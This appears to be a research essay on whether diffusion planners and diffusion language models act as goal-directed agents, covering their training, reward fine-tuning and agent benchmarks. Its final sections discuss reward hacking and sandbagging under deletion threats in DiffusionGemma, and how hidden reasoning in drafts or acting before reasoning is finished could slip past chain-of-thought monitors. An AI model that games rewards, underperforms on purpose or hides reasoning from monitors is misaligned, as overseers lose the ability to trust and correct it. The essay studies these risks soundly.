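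With the guide, the system explicitly represents an objective and revises its plan to score higher on it before any robot moves. This comes close to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Diffusion Veteran fits their description more clearly because it scores a list of candidate plans and keeps the best. V-JEPA 2-AC works the same way, but Diffusion Veteran has a better source of candidates.

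Replanning also lets a robot recover when somebody pushes it off course. A robot following a fixed plan would continue with movements that no longer make sense, while one that replans starts from its new position and heads for the goal again. From the outside, the simplest description of this robot is that it is trying to get somewhere, which is roughly the test Jeff Beck settles for.

| System | Searches with an explicit objective | Recovers when pushed off course | Adapts when its actions have new effects |
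| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided trajectory generator | No | No | No |
| Guided generator, plan followed to the end | Largely | No | No |
| Diffusion Policy with replanning | No | Often | No |
| Guided or selected plans with replanning | Yes | Often | Only with retraining |

The last column is Kenton and colleagues' test. A replanning loop with frozen weights fails it for the same reason as V-JEPA 2-AC. If somebody swapped a robot's left and right motors, retraining on recordings made after the swap would correct the plans. Diffusion Policy would rely on its human demonstrators to notice the change and operate the robot differently. A planner that collects its own runs, labels them with their rewards and retrains on them would adapt without anyone's help.

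## How diffusion language models write text and are trained on rewards

Diffusion planners took their method from image generators. The method is harder to apply to text because no word halfway between "cat" and "umbrella" could serve as a slightly noisy version of either. Until 2025, nearly all chatbots wrote their answers one token at a time. Diffusion language models now compete directly with those chatbots, so they are a good test of whether generating text differently makes a model less of an agent.

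### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

In February 2025, Nie, Zhu and colleagues presented LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it roughly as good overall as Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size that Meta had trained on 15 trillion. Further training on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

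Several other diffusion language models appeared the same year. Dream was another open model, with 7 billion parameters. The startup Inception sold Mercury as a commercial product, and ByteDance built Seed Diffusion. According to Comet's *Diffusion Language Models, From Scratch to Production*, Google's Gemini Diffusion is competitive with autoregressive models on coding benchmarks and generates text much faster. Speed is the main attraction of these models. An autoregressive model runs its network once for every token, while a diffusion model can fill in several tokens per run.

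The models then grew quickly. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reached 100 billion parameters in December 2025, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) continued the series the following August. Google released an open model, DiffusionGemma, on June 10, 2026. Google says the model writes up to four times faster on dedicated graphics processors (gihyo.jp, 2026). According to Comet, it loses some quality compared with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it is built from.

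Inception released Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens per second. It also reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster. These are all the company's own figures, and it compared Mercury 3 with models built for speed, not with the strongest ones.

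### Filling in the blanks

Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion, in which the noise consists of blanked-out words. To make a training example, the program picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and blanks each token of a text with probability t. The network receives what is left, including the words after each blank as well as those before it, and predicts the missing tokens. The loss is

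L = − average of [ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ]

where the sum runs over the blanked tokens, and the average is over texts, values of t and choices of blanks. The factor 1/t makes up for the varying number of blanks. In a ten-token text, t = 0.2 leaves two blanks on average, each counting five times, and t = 0.8 leaves eight, each counting 1.25 times. Like the image-diffusion loss, it gives a bound on the log-probability of the training data and doesn't depend on what anyone later does with the output.

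To write an answer, the program starts with a row of blanks and lowers the noise level in steps. In a step from level t to level s, the network predicts a token for every blank, and the program then turns a fraction s/t of the predictions back into blanks. In principle it should pick these at random, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to pick the predictions in which the network has the least confidence, a rule called low-confidence remasking.

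Suppose someone asks a model about its weekend and it answers in six words over three steps. The noise level falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0, so the program keeps two more words at each step. The percentages below are invented figures for the network's confidence in each proposal. Question marks stand for blanks.

| Step | It | rained | so | we | stayed | inside | Draft afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
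| 1 | 90% | 65% | 45% | 85% | 55% | 40% | It ? ? we ? ? |
| 2 | kept | 80% | 50% | kept | 65% | 50% | It rained ? we stayed ? |
| 3 | kept | kept | 90% | kept | kept | 90% | It rained so we stayed inside |

In standard masked diffusion, the program never changes a word it has kept. An image sampler can adjust every pixel until the last step, but a masked diffusion model that keeps "we" in step 1 has to fit the remaining words around it. Some newer systems can change words they have already filled in. Seed Diffusion does this, as jorgevanco explains in *Building diffusionGPT*, and *LLaDA2.1* (2026) adds similar token editing. DiffusionGemma uses random words as its noise instead of blanks, and Google DeepMind says that generating whole blocks of text lets the model correct itself.

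Filling several blanks in one step can also produce words that don't fit together, because the program picks each word independently of the others. Suppose that in step 3 only two endings make sense, "so we stayed inside" with probability 90% and "but we stayed outside" with probability 10%. If the program draws each word at random instead of taking the likeliest, it mixes the two endings 18% of the time, writing, for example, "It rained so we stayed outside".

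Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) points out that a masked model that filled in all its blanks in a single step would choose each word without regard to the others. It therefore needs a sequence of steps to write coherent text. Continuous diffusion language models, which add noise to numerical representations of the words, can in theory avoid this problem even with one step. Researchers largely abandoned them after 2023 but returned to them in 2026, mainly because their generation process is easier to compress into a few steps. They come closest to generating a whole text at once, but in practice this is still hard to do in a single step.

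### An average over word orders

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proves that the masked diffusion loss equals the autoregressive loss averaged over every order in which one could write the words. A text of two words, A and B, shows why. Let ℓ(A) be −log p(A), the loss for predicting A with B blank, and ℓ(A | B) the loss for predicting A with B visible.

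Both words are blank with probability t², and the loss is then (ℓ(A) + ℓ(B))/t. Only A is blank with probability t(1 − t), which gives ℓ(A | B)/t, and likewise for B. Multiplying each loss by its probability leaves a factor of t or 1 − t, and both of these average ½ as t varies from 0 to 1. The total is therefore

L = ½ · [ ℓ(A) + ℓ(B | A) ] + ½ · [ ℓ(B) + ℓ(A | B) ]

For a text of two words, A and B, the masked diffusion loss is the average of the loss for writing A before B and the loss for writing B before A. A six-word sentence has 720 possible orders, and the loss averages over all of them.

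Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, showed that sampling from a masked diffusion model with enough steps is similarly equivalent to filling in the blanks one at a time in random order, and that the network doesn't need to know the noise level. Their sampler uses this to run up to 20 times faster. They also found that rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic had made the generated text less varied, which improved its score on the usual measure of quality. Some of the reported advantage over autoregressive models therefore came from these errors.

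In its exact form, a masked diffusion model is an autoregressive model that fills in words in a random order. Filling several blanks per step is a faster approximation of this. If picking one word after another makes a chatbot an agent, the same argument applies to a masked diffusion model.

### Choosing where to write

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) divides each sampling step into choosing which positions to fill and choosing the words to put there. A left-to-right model only chooses the words, because it always fills the next position.

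With a perfect network, the order wouldn't matter, because the chain rule works in any order. But for a six-word sentence, a masked diffusion model has to learn to fill in 63 possible patterns of blanks, while a left-to-right autoregressive model has to learn only six. Kim and colleagues give theoretical evidence that, even for some simple artificial data, many patterns are too hard for any efficient algorithm to fill in. A good order can avoid the hard ones. When they used a Sudoku-trained model's own predictions to choose which cell to fill next, the share of puzzles it solved rose from under 7% to almost 90%, without any change to its weights. It also beat autoregressive models with seven times as many parameters that had been given the right order in training.

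Filling the most confident blanks first also changes what the model writes. For example, if two unrelated blanks should each get a common word 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, faithful sampling produces an average of 0.2 rare words per text. Under low-confidence remasking, the program draws both words, keeps the one with the higher probability and redraws the other. The average falls to 0.11, because most rare words are redrawn and usually replaced by common ones. The training loss still teaches the model to match the data, but the sampler has moved part of the way from drawing typical texts toward finding the most probable one.

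This seems to cause trouble in mathematics and programming. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Flexibility Trap* that models free to choose the order in which they fill in words tend to put off words like "Therefore" and "Since", which determine where an argument goes next. The same happens to "so" in the rainy weekend example. At the start, "so" has a probability of only 45%, and "but" would have led to a different story. By the time the program fills in that word, the surrounding words have largely determined which word fits.

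Ni and colleagues had LLaDA write up to 1,024 answers to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems when it had to write from left to right but not when it could choose the order, and only 0.6% the other way around. With a single attempt per problem, free order did about as well or better. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) attributes the gap over many attempts to the confidence rule, not to free order itself. That would fit the Sudoku result, since the cells a model is most confident about are usually forced, whereas the words it is least confident about in an argument may be the ones that most need a deliberate choice.

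Choosing the order in which to fill positions doesn't make a model much of an agent if the choice follows a fixed rule that ignores results. But developers can also train the choice with rewards. LLaDOU, one of the systems in Ni and colleagues' comparison, does this with an added module that selects which positions to fill, so it learns a kind of decision that a left-to-right model never has to make.

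### One block after another

Denoising an entire answer together is awkward in practice. The program has to fix the length in advance, and it can't store and reuse its calculations for earlier words, because those calculations change whenever later words do. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, solve both problems by dividing the text into blocks:

log p(x) = Σ log p(block b | all earlier blocks)

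The model writes the blocks from left to right and uses diffusion within each one. If a block is as long as the text, the method is ordinary diffusion, and if each block is one token long, it is autoregressive generation. Arriola and colleagues confirmed the one-token case in an experiment. After they adjusted the noise so that every token was blank during training, their model predicted text exactly as well as an autoregressive one.

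Many practical systems work this way. After instruction training, LLaDA can generate its answers in left-to-right blocks, and researchers commonly test it with blocks of 32 tokens. LLaDA2.1's developers run it with software for block diffusion. Google describes DiffusionGemma's method as "block-autoregressive multi-canvas sampling". According to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, each block is 256 tokens long, so an answer of 2,048 tokens would take eight blocks. *Set Diffusion* (2026) notes that a block diffusion model must finish each block before it starts the next. So DiffusionGemma may revise a paragraph or two as a whole, but it then keeps that text fixed, much as a chatbot does with each token.

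*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an exception, iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens. Every position in iLLaDA can influence every other. In announcing Mercury 3, Inception did not say whether the model writes in blocks.

### How likely was that answer?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to train chatbots on rewards. Like DDPO, the method for image generators, it makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely. GRPO does this by comparing a group of answers to the same question. To adjust an answer's probability, the training program has to compute that probability. This is easy for an autoregressive model, because one run of the network gives the probability of every token in the answer and the program multiplies them.

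A masked diffusion model could have produced the same answer by filling in its tokens in many orders, and the answer's exact probability must account for all of them. A 256-token answer has about 10^507 possible orders. If the network were perfectly consistent, any one order would give the right probability, but real networks give somewhat different probabilities for different orders. DDPO avoided a similar difficulty by treating each denoising step as a separate action.

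*d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster approximation. The program blanks the entire answer, runs the network once, and multiplies the probabilities the network gives to the words of the answer, treating the words as independent. It also blanks a random part of the question each time, which gives slightly different estimates for the same answer. This variation lets the program reuse each batch of answers for 12 or even 24 updates without overfitting, where two had been typical.

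The estimate is rough. In the rainy weekend example, multiplying the six percentages from step 1 gives the sentence a probability of about 5%. If the program always filled the blanks in the order shown and drew each word at random, it would write this sentence about 32% of the time. The one-run estimate is too low because it leaves out how much each word raises the probability of the others. GRPO uses the ratio between the estimates before and after an update, so part of the error cancels.

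### What the rewards achieved

Zhao and colleagues started from LLaDA, which had no reward training. They first trained it on 1,000 worked solutions, some of which include checking and backtracking, and then rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. They ran the reward training separately for each of four tasks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH500), reaching a target number by arithmetic on three given numbers (Countdown), and Sudoku on a four-by-four grid. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with answers of up to 256 tokens.

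| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond LLaDA's own | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Worked solutions | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Rewards | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Worked solutions, then rewards | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Training on rewards helped more than training on worked solutions on every task, and it helped most on the planning puzzles. The results slightly overstate how well the reward-trained models did, because Zhao and colleagues tested a saved version every 100 steps and reported the best. The final model still failed five out of six small Sudokus, even though Kim and colleagues' specialized network had solved most of its puzzles just by filling in the cells in a better order. The benefits of reward training carried over to answers of 128 and 512 tokens, though the training used only 256.

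Later methods mostly look for a better estimate of the probability. Ni and colleagues took the opposite approach with JustGRPO, which gives up free order during reward training. To find the probability of the next word, their program shows the network the answer so far, followed by blanks, and ignores its predictions for everything but the next position. Multiplying these probabilities gives an exact result, and standard GRPO then works without modification. Ni and colleagues also retrained LLaDA with three earlier methods under matching settings:

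| Method | Probability of an answer | GSM8K | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d1 | Estimated from one run with the whole answer blank | 83.8 | 39.2 |
| ESPO | Replaced by a lower bound | 84.7 | 40.3 |
| SPG | Replaced by upper and lower bounds | 86.9 | 41.8 |
| JustGRPO | Exact, from left to right | 89.1 | 45.1 |

A team that reruns competing methods may not get their best results, but the differences are large enough to suggest that this kind of training doesn't require the freedom to generate tokens in any order. During JustGRPO training, the diffusion model is a policy in exactly the same sense as an autoregressive model.

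After being trained to write one word at a time, the model can go back to filling in several blanks at once, and it keeps what it learned. On MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, JustGRPO raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when the model filled one blank per step and by 25.5 points when it filled about five. This is strong evidence that generating many words together does not protect a model from the effects of reward training.

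d1 gives every word of an answer the same credit for a good result. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) and *ForkGRPO* (2026) are both designed to assign credit more precisely. LLaDA2.1's developers adapted reward training to a model that can edit its own words, using their own way of estimating likelihoods.

### Trained to match data, at first

The argument that these models only learn to match data was accurate for the original LLaDA, which learned first from general text and then from examples of good responses, using essentially the same loss. Nie and colleagues gave the lack of training on rewards as the reason LLaDA performed slightly worse than the instruction-trained version of Llama 3. The iLLaDA paper says much the same about its model and adds that existing reward methods would work on it directly.

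We can also infer little about a model's tendencies from a pure data-matching loss if the model didn't start from scratch. DiffusionGemma's developers started with the weights of an autoregressive Gemma 4 model that had already been through post-training, according to arxiviq's summary of the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. Post-training usually includes rewards, so a diffusion model made this way may inherit tendencies that its own training never rewarded.

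How far rewards push a model toward agency depends on what they measure. For mathematics problems, a program compares the model's answer with a fixed solution, so the reward depends only on the text. For programming, Zhao and colleagues trained LLaDA on tasks with automatic tests, so the reward depends on what the code does when it runs. Such rewards conflict with LawZero's rule of consequence invariance. If the tests changed, training would produce a model that writes different code, so the model and its training together would meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion for an agent.

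The rewards in these experiments are still narrow, and the models are small. Ni and colleagues also cite evidence that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally, which would limit how much it can improve a weak model. But nothing about diffusion seems to prevent stronger reward training. Dieleman expects the new continuous models to make it easier, because once developers reduce sampling to a few steps, they can steer and fine-tune the model with rewards in ways that were difficult before.

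## How diffusion language models behave as agents

Reward training for diffusion language models has mostly used single answers, such as solved puzzles and short programs. An agent has to act repeatedly, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. A program can run any language model in such a loop. At each turn, the program shows the model its task and a record of events so far, and the model writes a short thought and an action. A tool or simulated environment carries out the action, and the program adds the result to the record. A diffusion model in this loop may write each action as a whole, but it still takes one action after another.

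### Household chores and tool calls

*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in this loop against two autoregressive models of about the same size. The tests included three sets of tasks from AgentBoard, a collection of simulated environments described in text: 134 household chores (ALFWorld), 90 science experiments (ScienceWorld) and 112 grid navigation problems (BabyAI). They also included 758 examples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right software tool in exactly the right format. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

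| Model | Type | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | BFCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Autoregressive | 76.1 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 57.8 |
| Ministral 8B | Autoregressive | 45.5 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 5.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Dream | Diffusion | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | Diffusion | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 15.0 |
| dLLM-Var | Diffusion | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 28.0 |

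The BFCL column overstates how well the weaker models use tools. Some of its examples offer no suitable tool, so the right response is to call nothing, and a model that can't produce a usable call passes them by default. Fast-dLLM v2 passed 99% of these examples and almost none of the others. On tasks that required several rounds of tool calls, all four diffusion models scored zero, and Qwen3-8B scored only 12.5%.

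In the simulated environments, the diffusion models often got stuck in what Lu and colleagues call retry loops, repeating the same action three or more times in a row. In tool calling, they tended to break the required format, for example by producing malformed JSON (a strict notation for structured data), although LLaDA more often left out a required value. Even when software combined three kinds of format repair, only 21% of the outputs became readable and only 14% were correct.

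Lu and colleagues blame the diffusion models' poor performance as agents on parallel generation, which they think weakens the dependence of later decisions on earlier ones and makes it harder to commit to part of a plan. But the same models were useful as assistants to an autoregressive agent. When Qwen3-8B was given only its most recent actions, it completed 28.4% of the simulated tasks on average. This rose to 34.9% when it also had its own summaries of earlier events, and to 40.5% when LLaDA wrote the summaries. So LLaDA could pick out the important information in a record of events, even though it rarely acted well on such a record.

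### Trying the same thing again

*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) traces the retry loops to the order in which these models fill in words. Most samplers put off the words predicted with the least confidence, as Ni and colleagues had noted. After a failed action, predictions about what to do instead are uncertain, but copying the failed action is an easy and confident prediction because it is already in the record word for word. The sampler therefore writes the copy before the model has properly taken the failure into account.

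To test whether the copying depends on the goal, the researchers collected 208 situations in ALFWorld in which an agent had repeated a failed action. They compared the probability of the repeated action with that of a sensible alternative, then swapped the task description for ten others. This reversed the ranking of the two actions in 6.6% of cases for LLaDA and 44.4% for Qwen, an autoregressive model. LLaDA scored the failed action higher on average whatever the task. Qwen had chosen the alternatives, which probably widened the gap between the models. The test also covers only moments when an agent was already stuck.

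In their remedy, the program has the model propose several actions, then blanks out the task description and measures how well the model can restore it from the record and each proposed action. A masked diffusion model can do this easily because it can fill in blanks anywhere. To see why this helps, suppose the robot has to heat a mug, the only other possible task is cleaning it, and the two are equally likely. The first two columns of figures give the probabilities that a faithful model would assign to each action. The actual model multiplies the weight of the failed action by 50.

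| Next action | If the task is heating | If the task is cleaning | Model's choice when heating | Choice after reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the failed action | 10% | 10% | 85% | 33% |
| Go to the microwave | 80% | 10% | 14% | 59% |
| Go to the sink | 10% | 80% | 2% | 7% |

The probability that the task is heating is 80/(80 + 10), or about 89%, if the agent goes to the microwave, and 11% if it goes to the sink. Repeating the failed action is equally likely under both tasks, so it scores 50%. Inflating its weight equally for both tasks doesn't change this. Choosing actions in proportion to these scores gives the last column.

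This method reduced repetition in all 16 tested combinations of model, environment and sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is), and raised the average success rate in 13 of them. LLaDA's success rate on household chores rose from 8.7% to 16.2% at the higher temperature tested. Scoring the same number of proposed actions in the ordinary direction usually worked less well, so the benefit didn't come just from considering more options. But most attempts still failed, and Qiu and colleagues note that avoiding repetition is only part of acting well.

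### The same training for both

The models in these comparisons had no special training for the tasks. By contrast, Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model as agents in *DLLM Agent*, using the same records of agents at work. Both models had 7 billion parameters and came from Huawei's openPangu family. They used the same tools and could take at most 15 turns per question. The researchers tested them on 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese benchmark of hard web research problems whose answers never appear on the first page of search results.

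| Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Attempts with an explicit overall plan | 38% | 62% |
| Attempts with an unusable tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The diffusion agent was also more than 30% faster overall. On questions that both agents answered correctly, it corrected itself an average of two times after finding contradictory evidence, compared with 11 times for the autoregressive agent. The training only taught the models to imitate the records and didn't reward finishing quickly, so Zhen and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model generates its actions. They think that revising an action as a whole helps the diffusion agent consider all of a question's conditions before it commits to a candidate answer.

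The results by type of question fit this explanation, but the numbers are so small that a few lucky searches could have produced any of the differences. The published percentages work out to 8 correct answers for the autoregressive agent and 4 for the diffusion agent on questions where each fact leads to the next, 3 and 6 on questions where the answer has to meet several independent conditions, and 2 and 4 on questions that require reconciling conflicting evidence.

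The diffusion agent still had trouble formatting its tool calls. One question described a folk-style song without naming it and asked where the singer's best-known female student came from. The diffusion agent identified the song and the singer within 10 turns, then got stuck in a loop of faulty tool calls while looking up the student. The autoregressive agent had found nothing by turn 15, but when the researchers let it continue, it reached the answer at turn 32.

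### Why the results differ

Training is probably the main reason that diffusion models did so badly in one study and performed competitively in the other. Lu and colleagues tested the models as their developers had released them, and they say that targeted training might remove some of the failures. *DLLM-Searcher* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training matters. The researchers found that existing diffusion models often got the format of search requests wrong. They then trained one on successful searches by stronger models, and after that on pairs of its own attempts, one that had reached the right answer and one that hadn't. The trained model performed about as well as mainstream autoregressive search agents on four sets of questions that require combining several facts.

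The starting model matters too. The openPangu diffusion model was adapted from an autoregressive one, and Zhen and colleagues kept the ordinary next-token loss in its training, at half the weight of the diffusion loss, partly to preserve what it had inherited. But starting from an autoregressive model isn't enough, since Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and completed less than 1% of the household chores. And because the two openPangu models differ in more than how they generate text, the differences in their results may not all come from diffusion.

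The tasks were also very different. Household chores usually involve steps that depend on one another, such as finding a mug before washing it, and the trained diffusion agent did worse on questions with a similar structure. Both agents failed more than four in five questions on the web research benchmark, so their equal scores there don't show that they would do equally well on easier tasks.

### Mercury 3 at work

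Commercial diffusion models are much more advanced than these small research models. According to Inception, customers use Mercury 3 in agents that navigate websites, search for information and answer support requests. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, tested it on 50 live-website navigation tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark. Mercury 3 completed half of them, significantly more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and took as many steps as a frontier model. With only 50 tasks, that result has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points.

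Speed matters more for agents than for ordinary chatbots because the delays add up across steps. An agent that takes 40 steps and writes 250 tokens at each produces 10,000 tokens. Mercury 3 writes those in about 9 seconds, whereas a model one-eighth as fast would need about 75. The agent can also use the time saved to make extra attempts, which makes it more capable without any change to the model.

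*Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) reports that Inception used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to make the model itself 16% faster, on top of the gains from the company's own engineers. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a form of recursive self-improvement. Inception hasn't described how the agents divided the work or how much people guided them. But making software faster usually means trying a change, measuring the result and keeping what helps, and a system that does this selects its actions for their effects.

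### Poor agents and agents without goals

The early failures are not evidence that diffusion models don't pursue goals, since a beginner who loses every game of chess is still trying to win. In LawZero's scheme, the ability to carry out a task is mostly a matter of intelligence, which is separate from goal-directedness. A system that is bad at reaching goals may be less dangerous for now, but that protection disappears as it improves.

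The task-swapping experiment comes closest to measuring goal-directedness, because it tests whether the choice of action depends on the goal. When LLaDA was stuck, it hardly responded to the goal. Reversing the question improved its choices without changing its weights, so the network already contained information about which actions suited which task, but ordinary sampling made poor use of it. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the claim that diffusion models lack goals, since a different sampler or more training can make the same kind of model more responsive to them.

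Cannell's point that failed plans are harmless is partly true of malformed tool calls, since the software rejects them. But after agent training, only 6.4% of the diffusion agent's attempts contained a malformed call, and an agent could recover from it on the next turn. The software will carry out a well-formed call even if its contents are wrong.

Diffusion models are catching up with autoregressive models in their skill as agents. LLaDA and its contemporaries completed almost none of the household chores, but small diffusion models with agent training can match comparable autoregressive ones at web research, and companies now sell agents that run on Mercury 3. In all these cases, the user or the developer supplied the goal. None of the studies tested whether a diffusion model has goals of its own that persist from one task to another.

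### Few tests for misbehavior

Very little research has tested diffusion language models for misaligned behavior. There appear to be no published experiments on reward hacking in these models, or on goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. The closest evidence on reward hacking concerns image generators, where *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes it as a well-known problem.

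Google DeepMind, which developed DiffusionGemma, ran a few tests of deception on it in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026). In one, the researchers asked the model questions about a chart after removing the image, to see whether it would lie about having completed the task, which it never did. In another, the researchers threatened the model with deletion if it showed advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons, to see whether it would deliberately give wrong answers. They could not compare DiffusionGemma with its autoregressive counterpart, Gemma 4, on this test because at least one of the two reacted too weakly to the threat.

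These results are mildly reassuring about one model in one situation. The researchers designed the tests to measure whether an observer could detect misbehavior, so they provide little evidence of how often a diffusion model would misbehave under pressure. Testing for reward hacking would be fairly easy. Researchers could train a diffusion model and a similar autoregressive one on programming tasks with some faulty tests, then count how often each learns to exploit the faults. Most of the tools exist, since methods such as d1 already reward diffusion models for code that passes automatic tests.

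### Reading the drafts

Developers often check for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. An autoregressive model can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token, so it usually has to write out long reasoning in text that people can read. DiffusionGemma revises a block of 256 tokens many times before finishing it, so it could in principle do much of its reasoning during revisions that don't appear in the final text.

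The drafts aren't purely text, either. For each position, DiffusionGemma passes a word and a list of numbers to the next step. The numbers are an average over the representations of all possible words, weighted by their current probabilities. If the model gives "9" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40%, the list blends the two. Engels and colleagues measured the longest chain of calculation that the model can perform without passing through something readable. If people can't interpret the drafts, this chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4. If they can, it is only 1.1 times as long. (The larger figure assumes 48 denoising steps, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16.)

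To find out which figure is more realistic, they removed the information about individual words with a probability below 3%. Since probabilities add up to one, this leaves at most 33 words per position. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They then examined the remaining words in responses to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of these words matched or closely resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one. The drafts were mostly guesses at the final text rather than a separate private language, although the words that didn't match could still contain something important.

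Some drafts do show reasoning that is missing from the finished text. The researchers asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800 and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. At one point the top answer in the drafts was "12", then "9" (which is right only if 400 itself counts), and finally "8", after the model had filled in the reasoning that came later in the text. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the number first, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the final text would have missed this step.

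Standard masked diffusion models can't do this, because every word in their drafts stays in the finished text. But their drafts still show the order in which the words appeared. If the answer appears in the first step and the explanation over the next ten, the explanation may have had little influence on the answer.

The order in which a diffusion language model settles on its tokens is hard to read from its drafts. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma settled on each token. The model worked roughly from left to right, but it typically settled 13 to 26 tokens in a single step, and nobody can tell from the drafts which of those came first. Reading every draft would also take much more work than reading the final text once.

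Written chains of thought can also be incomplete. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that language models sometimes keep writing out their reasoning without disclosing that they are already confident of an answer, even though researchers can detect that confidence in the models' internal activity. So it makes more sense to compare the readability of a diffusion model's drafts with that of real chains of thought than with a perfect record of how a model reached its answer.

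Engels and colleagues made such a comparison using only the models' written output. In some tests, they added a hint to a question, and a second model judged from the response whether the hint had influenced the answer. In others, the second model looked for evidence that the first had used a theorem needed for the solution. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder. However, DiffusionGemma writes its blocks from left to right, and its responses spanned many blocks, so the tests provide little information about reasoning within a single block.

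Diffusion agents can also act before they finish writing their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues made their search agent about 15% faster by having it write its search request first and fill in its reasoning while waiting for the results. However, a monitor meant to approve the reasoning before the agent acts couldn't do so, because the reasoning would be unfinished.

Engels and colleagues warn that the drafts could become much harder to interpret if developers trained such models heavily on rewards for results. They suggest training a version of DiffusionGemma to plan during denoising and hide the plan from its final answer, to test whether reading the drafts would reveal it. This question would matter more for models with larger blocks, where an entire chain of reasoning could form within one block.
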